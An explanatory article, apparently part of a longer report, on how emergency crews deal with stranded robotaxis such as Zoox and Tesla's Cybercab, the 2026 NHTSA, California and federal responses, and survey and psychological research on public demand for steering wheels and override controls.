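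A Zoox that can't move under its own power needs a tow, preferably on a flatbed truck. Even the support team at the scene cannot release its electronic parking brake, so Zoox has tow crews put skates under the tyres. The car weighs 2,650 kilograms, and dragging it along a level road with all four wheels locked takes a force of nearly two tonnes, compared with about 30 kilograms to keep it rolling if the wheels could turn. If no support team is available, police can push the car with a patrol car's push bumpers, but this may damage the Zoox's sensors.

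Tesla's Cybercab has a joystick on its touchscreen instead of a steering wheel. Officers must be in uniform to use it, and a Tesla representative first checks their badge through the car's camera, according to SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*. Tesla can also move the car remotely.

If neither method works, people may be able to push the Cybercab, provided it still has low-voltage power and there is little risk of fire or electric shock. They steer it by turning the front tyres by hand, according to Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs*. The car should be in neutral or tow mode first, because pushing it in any other mode can overheat the motor and, if electrical parts are exposed, give people a shock.

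Emergency crews may also need a car to stay still, for example while they free someone from underneath it. Tesla's *Cybercab Rescue Sheet* warns that the Cybercab can move quietly or restart instantly until it is fully shut down. Crews should phone Tesla to immobilise it and then chock the wheels. They can also disable the car without Tesla's help by opening the bonnet and cutting a cable loop, but then nobody can drive it away.

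### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars about what he called a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. According to NHTSA, the cars had entered places where crews were dealing with an emergency and had got in the way of firefighters and ambulances. They had also missed obvious signs of an emergency, such as smoke, traffic cones and flashing lights. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". He wanted solutions by the end of the month, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

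NHTSA described the letter as a call to action, so it was not a binding order, but the agency can order recalls. Zoox announced its own recall nine days later.

The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) considers Waymo the obvious target because it was running driverless cars in 11 American cities and had been involved in several well-known incidents. Waymo also has by far the most cars, so it would probably have the most incidents even if its cars performed better than other companies'.

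Morrison mostly wanted cars that recognise an emergency and keep out of the way. Such cars would help more than any manual control, because an officer can move a car only after it has caused a delay.

### Counts and response times

Austin received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos between July 2024 and early March 2026, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). That is about nine a month. The city's published count leaves out unreported incidents and doesn't include how long each incident lasted.

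San Francisco has more detailed figures, but they cover one unusually bad day. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold on one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The mayor contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. The 1,593 stops may include several by the same car, and most may have had nothing to do with emergency crews.

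Two days before the power cut, the city's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), had written to California's DMV about similar problems. It said companies had taken as long as 90 minutes to send someone to a stranded car, including when several cars were obstructing an emergency, but it gave no average. It asked the DMV to require companies to report each month how many emergency calls they answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes.

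The SFMTA also described a crash in which a car overturned near a motorway slip road, injuring the people inside. Firefighters found as many as five or six driverless cars stopped nearby. They couldn't tell from the outside whether the cars would stay still, so they had to build barriers to protect themselves and their patients.

### California's 2026 rules

California passed a law in 2024 to deal with such problems, and the DMV's new rules, approved on 28 April 2026, put it into effect. Since 1 July, companies have had to run an emergency telephone line and answer it within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice link that lets a nearby officer reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be aware of the car's situation but may be in another country, since the DMV accepts foreign driving licences.

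Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet, but there is no deadline for the cars to leave. A car that has broken down cannot leave.

The law, which FindLaw reproduces, says that if a car has an "override system", meaning one that "allows someone physically present to move the vehicle", the company must let police and firefighters use it in an emergency to immobilise or move the car, and must train them. It does not require every car to have such a system, though some summaries, such as the one in Automotive Testing Technology International, list "access to manual vehicle override systems", which sounds as if it does.

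The law ties this definition to an older section on how an operator takes control. According to a copy on LegiScan, that section requires an easily accessible way to turn off the automation and several ways to take control, "including, without limitation", the brake, accelerator pedal or steering wheel. Other devices can therefore count too. The Cybercab's joystick seems to fit the main definition because it lets someone inside move the car, but it is less clear that one joystick amounts to several ways of taking control.

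A car without a wheel can comply with the override rule by having no override. The version in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also applies only if the car has one. The company must still have a remote operator who can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Read literally, the "or" lets a company comply just by immobilising the car, which would not clear the way for an ambulance stuck behind it.

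The California DMV clearly had cars like the Zoox in mind. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a human can drive a stranded car that has manual controls, while a remote driver can support one with "no manual driving controls".

The override rule gives companies a reason to leave out controls for emergency crews. Only companies that fit one have to give crews access, train them and keep the training up to date. I doubt that this alone would persuade any company to remove a control, but it is odd to put the extra work on the companies whose cars are easier to move.

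Enforcement also relies heavily on what the companies report about themselves. They certify in their permit applications that they meet the 30-second limits, a form of self-certification the SFMTA had objected to in the draft. They must now report each time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs someone to drive or retrieve it, including how long it was there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The DMV can respond by reducing a company's fleet or operating hours, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

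The rules set no time limit for sending someone to the scene. A state bill, SB 1246, would set standards for remote operators and for local technicians who attend incidents. It was awaiting an Assembly vote in August (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

### The federal bill

Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, announced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act on 28 July 2026, alongside the city's mayor, fire chief and police chief. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, the bill would require a 24-hour hotline for officials, a process for telling cars to avoid an area, and minimum national standards written by NHTSA. Companies would also have to produce their emergency guides and rescue sheets in a uniform format.

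SFCTA's list of the bill's main provisions includes no control inside the car. PolicyRisk's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* lists the bill as "Introduced", the first stage in Congress. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Mullin or someone else would have to reintroduce it.

### Should emergency crews have their own control?

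The best argument for a reserved control is that the person at the scene can see what is happening and may have no time to explain it. The SFMTA describes driverless cars that drove up to an emergency and then could not leave. According to the companies, people or equipment were too close. The software was presumably right to be cautious, but a firefighter with a joystick could have asked everyone to step back and then edged the car out.

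The control would have to move the car, which AAMVA's brake pedal could not do, but a low speed would be enough. At 5 km/h, a car crosses a 20-metre junction in about 14 seconds.

A low speed limit would also make the control much less useful to thieves, who would need an hour to get 5 kilometres away in a car covered in cameras. The more serious risk is that someone with a convincing uniform and badge might take over a car with a passenger inside. Tesla's check by a human representative offers some protection, but a hurried employee looking at a badge through a camera may not spot a good fake.

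People will try to misuse any control they find. In 2023 activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. On 7 September 2026 a passenger, Matthew Skrzypczak, got into a Cybercab and found the joystick already on the screen, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*. He tried to drive the car, apparently without success. The incident may also matter to NHTSA's audit, because the agency asked Tesla whether a passenger could set the car in motion from the touchscreen.

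Training is harder to solve. Waymo has trained more than 35,000 emergency workers in person, but the United States has well over a million police officers and firefighters. Procedures also vary by vehicle and company. Waymo has separate guides for its Jaguar and its newer model, the Ojai, while Motional (2026) directs crews in Nevada first to its own staff, who sit in the front seat or follow in another car. Green indicators on a Zoox mean that the automation is on, while The Autopian's *The First Responders Guide to the Tesla Cybercab Was Released* reports that a Cybercab's hazard lights flash at double speed when the automation is off.

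Standard guides like those Mullin proposes would only make it easier to look up how robotaxi companies' procedures differ. An officer who deals with a stranded robotaxi twice a year is unlikely to remember five procedures. The companies could instead agree on a common control, like the firefighters' mode in American lifts.

A convenient control could also shift work from the companies to the public. The SFMTA says police and firefighters should not have to serve as "valets" for broken-down robotaxis at taxpayers' expense. No city has enough officers to deal with hundreds of stranded cars during a power cut, so a control for emergency crews should come with a deadline for the company to send its own staff.

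A manual control would be most useful when nobody can reach the company, but the existing procedures all depend on reaching it. Even in Nashville, the officer spoke to Waymo before using an ordinary steering wheel. California requires a backup communications network for driverless test cars, which helps if one network fails but not if every operator is busy. A Zoox should pull over if it loses its connection, but if it blocks a fire station, the crew would have to tow or push it.

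A physical key would work without a connection, as it does in a lift. But police would lose some, and thieves would want a key that opened every robotaxi in a city. A better option might be an electronic pass that works for a single shift and that the car can check offline. When the car has a connection, the company could still watch through the cameras and cut off anyone who should not be driving.

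## What the public says about steering wheels, and what an unused override changes

Most people who want a steering wheel in a driverless car want to be able to take over while they are riding in it. Large majorities have told pollsters so for more than ten years. Meanwhile, many people have started riding in cars without that option.

### The Michigan surveys and other early polls

In 2015 the University of Michigan surveyed 505 American drivers, and 96.2% wanted a fully self-driving car to have a steering wheel and pedals or something equivalent (Callaway, *Most Americans want to put the brakes on self-driving cars*, 2015). A year later Schoettle and Sivak asked 618 drivers the same questions, and 94.5% wanted these controls (*Motorists' Preferences for Different Levels of Vehicle Automation*, 2016). The difference is small enough to be due to chance. At least 92% of men, of women and of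 every age group wanted the controls.

The survey asked whether people would prefer such a car to "still have a steering wheel plus gas and brake pedals (or some other controls)" so that a driver could take over. They could answer only yes or no. The question didn't mention any drawbacks, such as a higher price or less room, so respondents had little reason to say no. It also covered more than steering wheels, since a joystick would have counted as "some other controls".

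Most drivers who preferred a fully self-driving car still wanted controls in it. In 2016, 15.5% of the drivers surveyed preferred complete self-driving to any other level of automation, but only 5.5% of the whole sample said no to controls. So at least 64% of those who preferred complete self-driving must have wanted controls.

Two companies in the car business published similar results in 2016. One was Volvo, whose survey found that 92% of consumers wanted a steering wheel in a driverless car and 88% thought the technology should respect "the love of driving", according to Digital Trends' *Volvo study says people want to maintain control of driverless cars*. A Volvo manager concluded that the wheel was necessary until people no longer needed it to feel in control. Volvo had a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells cars to people who drive them, but the conclusion is consistent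 with the Michigan surveys.

Kelley Blue Book, a car-pricing company, found that 80% of respondents wanted the option of taking manual control of a driverless car. But 64% preferred to be in full control of their vehicle at all times, so many of the 80% may not have wanted a driverless car at all. *American Drivers Still Have Plenty of Concerns About Self-Driving Cars* (Mukherjee, 2016) reports that one question in this poll did require a trade-off between personal control and collective safety, and 51% put control first while 49% put safety first.

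### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Few recent surveys ask about manual controls, and their questions differ from Michigan's. The most useful one polled 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. Batur and Pendyala report in *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* that 74% wanted to be able to take control manually if something went wrong.

This doesn't show that people care less about controls than they did in 2016, because the new survey included adults who don't drive and let people answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed. An older poll by AAA, the American motoring organisation, had a similar question and result. According to METRO Magazine, 72% said they would feel safer in a self-driving car if they could take over when something went wrong. Only 47% said the same about knowing that the car had passed rigorous tests, although good testing, unlike a steering wheel, protects a passenger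 who is asleep or can't drive.

A 2025 survey by the research firm AutoPacific seems to contradict all the others. The firm asked nearly 18,000 Americans who planned to buy a new vehicle within three years which features they wanted. According to Jalopnik's *It Sure Sounds Like Drivers Are Getting Less Apprehensive About Hands-Off ADAS*, 38% wanted fully autonomous driving with no steering wheel and no option to drive, and 37% wanted a version that let the owner drive.

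If nearly everyone wanted a steering wheel, the second version should have been far more popular. But these buyers picked features from a long list and did not have to choose between the two versions. Some may have noticed "fully autonomous" and paid little attention to the rest. The sample was also young for new-car buyers, with a median age of 39. The result is a good reason to doubt that 94.5% of people would insist on a wheel when buying a car, but it is weak evidence that 38% would be happy without one.

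Two other recent surveys partly address the question. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that most Americans still want the option of taking the wheel, citing a survey by Kelley Blue Book's owner, Cox Automotive, but gives no percentage. In October 2025, Gallup found that 73% of Americans would rather own a car they drive themselves, almost the same as in 2018 (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). Gallup asked who would do the driving, so the result doesn't show whether the 19% who would own or lease a driverless car want controls in it.

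### Polls about trust

Most polls ask only whether people would feel comfortable in a driverless car. In February 2026, 71% of American adults said they would not, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). In a YouGov poll of eight countries, 73% of Britons said they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car, compared with 63% of Americans and 44% of Singaporeans, according to Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*.

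People who live in cities with robotaxis may be less hostile to self-driving cars. In a 2026 poll of San Francisco voters, 42% called them a good thing and 18% reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*.

AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that U.S. drivers' trust rose for Level 2 systems, in which they still have to watch the road, and fell for Levels 4 and 5, the most automated. Of the 316 drivers who took the survey twice, several years apart, the foundation's percentages imply that about 111 moved to a lower preferred level of automation and 74 to a higher one.

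The same survey lists the loss of hands-on driving as one possible concern about Level 5 cars. The most common concern, shared by 80.6% of drivers, was that the car would malfunction. People also say a malfunction is when they want to take over, so polls about trust and polls about steering wheels may partly measure the same fear.

### What people do when they can ride

By November 2026, Zoox had carried more than 1 million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas in cars with no steering wheel or pedals, according to the Los Angeles Times. In August, another half a million people were on its waiting list, according to the newspaper's *Zoox to begin paid rides following first-of-its-kind regulatory approval* (2026). The rider total may count regular customers more than once, and many of the rides were free. Tesla's service is too new to add much. When it began, the company had only 45 Cybercabs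 in its Texas fleet, according to Ewing's *Tesla begins offering rides in a car without a steering wheel*.

These riders may not have changed their minds about steering wheels. Taxi passengers have never had controls, and someone can be content with that and still want a wheel in their own car. Riders who choose a Zoox over a Waymo don't give up any control either, because Waymo's passengers aren't allowed to drive. A much better test would be whether private buyers choose a Cybercab over a similar car with a wheel.

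The Harris Poll UK's *We'll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them* classes 31% of people as willing to try a driverless taxi before they are fully comfortable with the idea. One rider, a retired engineer who took a Zoox in Las Vegas, told Mint that he found the missing driver disconcerting but felt at ease after a few minutes.

#### Do rides change minds?

In the Cox survey, 83% of people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle said their view of the technology had improved. In a later version of their brief, Batur and Pendyala report that 72% of riders would feel comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, compared with 21% of everyone else.

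People who are already comfortable with self-driving cars are more likely to ride in one, so riders' comfort doesn't show that the ride caused it. Riders also differ from the public in age and education. In the same survey, 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. People with graduate degrees were almost six times as likely to have done so as those with some college education.

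About 7% of adults had taken a ride, and about 25% of all adults felt comfortable riding alone. If no ride had ever changed anyone's mind, people who were already comfortable would have to be roughly eight times as likely as everyone else to have taken a ride to produce the gap between 72% and 21%. That difference is no bigger than the one between age groups. Rides probably do reassure some people, since so many say so, but the gap alone isn't enough to tell how many.

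Researchers can avoid some of this problem by questioning the same people before and after a ride, but people who are frightened of driverless cars may not volunteer. Another limitation, according to Wang (2025), is that such a comparison shows little about how trust changes during the trip. In a later study, Wang and colleagues therefore had robotaxi passengers think aloud as the car dealt with traffic.

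Riding in a driverless car seems to affect people's desire for manual control much less than their trust. Batur and Pendyala found that people who had never ridden in one were just as likely to want manual control as those who had. Since riders trust the cars far more, this suggests that the wish for a steering wheel is not simply distrust. Manual control may also be easy to agree with, because few people would turn down an extra way out "if something goes wrong".

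### Why people value a control they never use

A steering wheel that goes unused for years could still be worth having, like a fire extinguisher, if the person in the car could use it well in an emergency. A control can also help people while it goes unused, by changing how they experience something unpleasant.

In experiments in the late 1960s, the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer played people bursts of loud, unpredictable noise. They gave some participants a button that would stop the noise, but said they would prefer that the participants not press it. People with the button generally left it alone, so they heard as much noise as the others. Afterwards, they spent longer trying to solve impossible puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes than those without the button. Knowing they could stop the noise seems to have made it less of a strain.

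A nervous passenger might get the same benefit from a stop button. The experiment is weaker evidence about steering wheels, because a passenger who grabs the wheel has to drive, while pressing a button takes no skill.

People also tend to overestimate what their control achieves. The psychologist Ellen Langer called this the illusion of control. In one experiment she published in 1975, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket, while others took the one the seller gave them. When Langer's team later asked what they would sell their tickets for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

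A steering wheel, unlike a lottery ticket, gives its user some real control, so any illusion is about how much safer that control makes the driver. Frank McKenna tested a related idea in a 1993 paper, *It won't happen to me*. People thought they were less likely than average to have an accident when driving, but showed no such optimism about accidents as passengers. This suggests that they were relying on their own skill more than on luck. At least some of them must have been wrong, and someone who overrates their own driving will also overrate the value of being able to take over.

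A manual control that makes a ride less stressful does some good even if nobody touches it. But if people want the control because they overestimate their own skill, they may use it when they shouldn't.

### The forecasting experiments

The best-known evidence that a little control has a large effect comes from a study of forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict students' scores on a standardised maths test from facts such as each student's favourite subject. They told participants that a statistical model's predictions were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Before starting, each participant chose whether to rely on the model or on their own judgement.

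In the first experiment, only 32% of participants chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About three-quarters chose it if they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or if they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts. People with some control did better overall because more of them used the model.

In the second experiment, some people could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, some by up to 5, some by up to 2, and some not at all. Between 68% and 71% of each group that could make changes chose the model, compared with 47% of those who could not. The limit of 2 percentiles was about a ninth of the model's average error, so changes that small could hardly have affected the results much. People evidently wanted some influence over the forecasts but did not care much about the amount.

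In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use a model for later forecasts.

These findings may not apply to cars. Unlike a passenger who takes the wheel at 100 km/h, the participants risked only a little money on a bad forecast, could think for as long as they liked, and worked under limits set by the researchers that kept them from doing much damage.

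But the experiments don't really support adding a steering wheel, because a wheel gives complete control. The closest equivalent in a robotaxi would be to let passengers make small adjustments, such as asking the car to drive more gently, leave a larger gap or take another road, while the software blocks anything unsafe. If passengers behave like Dietvorst's forecasters, these choices might make them much more willing to ride. Researchers would have to test this in a car, since passengers worried about a malfunction may not care about choosing the route.

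### Override and trust in cars

Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022), in *EMMI*, cite research showing that people generally trust automation more when they can overrule it. They report that one of these papers, by Kristin Schaefer and Edward Straub on removing the steering wheel and pedals, found that being able to override the car raised trust even among people who never did so.

Oetermann and colleagues also warn that overriding can be dangerous if the passenger has not been following the traffic. They propose "indirect vehicle guidance", in which the passenger influences what the car does without steering it. This is much like the limited adjustments in the forecasting experiments. The paper sets out a plan for developing and testing the idea, so it is not evidence that the idea works.

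Waung and McAuslan studied how people's trust in a car depended on the manufacturer's priorities and on how much control passengers had. According to UM-Dearborn, their university, trust was lowest when the company focused on getting to market quickly and passengers had less control. Giving passengers more control made up for the concern about the rush to market.

This result is worrying. A company that is rushing may well produce worse software, so people are right to be suspicious. A steering wheel should ease that suspicion only if passengers could use it to avoid crashes the software would otherwise cause. The driving simulator experiment by George and colleagues gives little reason to expect that they could, since people who felt more in control did not react faster.

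Zoellick (2021) found that for people in focus groups on automated buses, more control over the technology meant less uncertainty, and so more trust. Some theories instead treat trust and control as opposites, on the grounds that someone who trusts a machine has no need to control it. Parents in the passenger seat are similarly willing to trust a teenage driver a little because they can still intervene, and if nothing goes wrong, they trust the teenager more next time. A manual control could likewise be useful for a few months and then become unnecessary, but people would need some other way to develop trust in a car without one.

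### Driving as a skill and a freedom

Some people value the steering wheel for reasons unrelated to safety. The philosopher Matthew Crawford argues in *Why We Drive* (2020) that driving is worth doing for its own sake. A skilled driver feels the road through the car and responds almost without thinking. Driving also takes attention and trust in strangers, as when drivers at a busy junction without lights use small movements and glances to work out who goes first.

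Crawford thinks people lose something when a machine drives for them, even perfectly. They get less practice at a demanding skill and at governing themselves, and come to depend on companies that decide how the car behaves and collect data about where it goes. The astronauts had a similar objection to being mere passengers, although they had spent years training for the job and a commuter has not.

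Gallup found that 73% of respondents would rather own a car they drive themselves, which suggests that many people want to do the driving, though some may simply think it is safer. But plenty of driving is boring, and Jalopnik reports that 48% of people planning to buy a car in AutoPacific's 2025 survey wanted one that could safely drive itself so that they could do other things, up from 38% the year before.

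Crawford's argument also gives little reason to put an override in a robotaxi. People get no practice from a steering wheel they never touch, and someone who takes over once a year will not feel the road as a skilled driver does. The argument supports letting people own and drive ordinary cars, which robotaxis do not prevent. The argument would matter a great deal if governments banned human driving, or if insurers made it unaffordable because automation was much safer.

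An obvious reply to Crawford is that a car that needs no driver gives freedom to people who can't drive, as blind and disabled people told California's regulators. Many others expect to need it one day. In a study by J.D. Power (2026), a consumer research company, around a quarter of people in each demographic group said automated vehicles would be most valuable in retirement. A quarter also saw high value in them for temporary needs such as medical appointments or limited mobility. But 30% said automated vehicles would never be valuable to them, and older people are so far the least likely to have ridden in one.

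The two freedoms conflict less than they seem to. Someone who no longer drives can take a car without a steering wheel while a neighbour drives a car that has one. They do conflict over safety, because anyone who drives for pleasure puts other people at some risk. If automated cars became ten times as safe as human drivers, it would be harder to justify that risk by saying that driving is a skill worth having. But Gallup found that 58% of Americans thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-operated vehicles, up from 47% in 2018.

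### Reassuring controls that do very little

If a robotaxi company found that passengers were calmer with a large red button beside the seat, it could fit one that only lights up and plays a soothing message. Most passengers would never press it, and calm passengers might be less likely to open a door in traffic. If reassurance were all that mattered, the fake button would be better than a real one, because it would be cheaper and could never cause a rear-end collision.

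If the stop button were unconnected, a passenger in a car filling with smoke would press it, wait for the car to stop and lose time they could have spent calling for help. The company would also have persuaded people to get in by giving them a false belief about their safety, and many would presumably have refused if they had known. An unconnected door-close button in a lift is harmless by comparison, since nobody decides to take the lift because of it.

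A control can have a limited effect without misleading the people who use it. A button that stops the car slowly may be the best design on a motorway, as long as passengers know that the stop isn't immediate. If the button looks like an emergency stop, they will reasonably expect it to work like one. Similarly, a steering wheel that the software ignores above a certain speed is acceptable only if the person holding it knows about the limit.

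The forecasting experiments suggest that a company could label a control honestly without spoiling the effect. Participants who could move each forecast by only 2 percentiles knew exactly how little they could change, yet they were about as likely to choose the model as those who could move it by 10.
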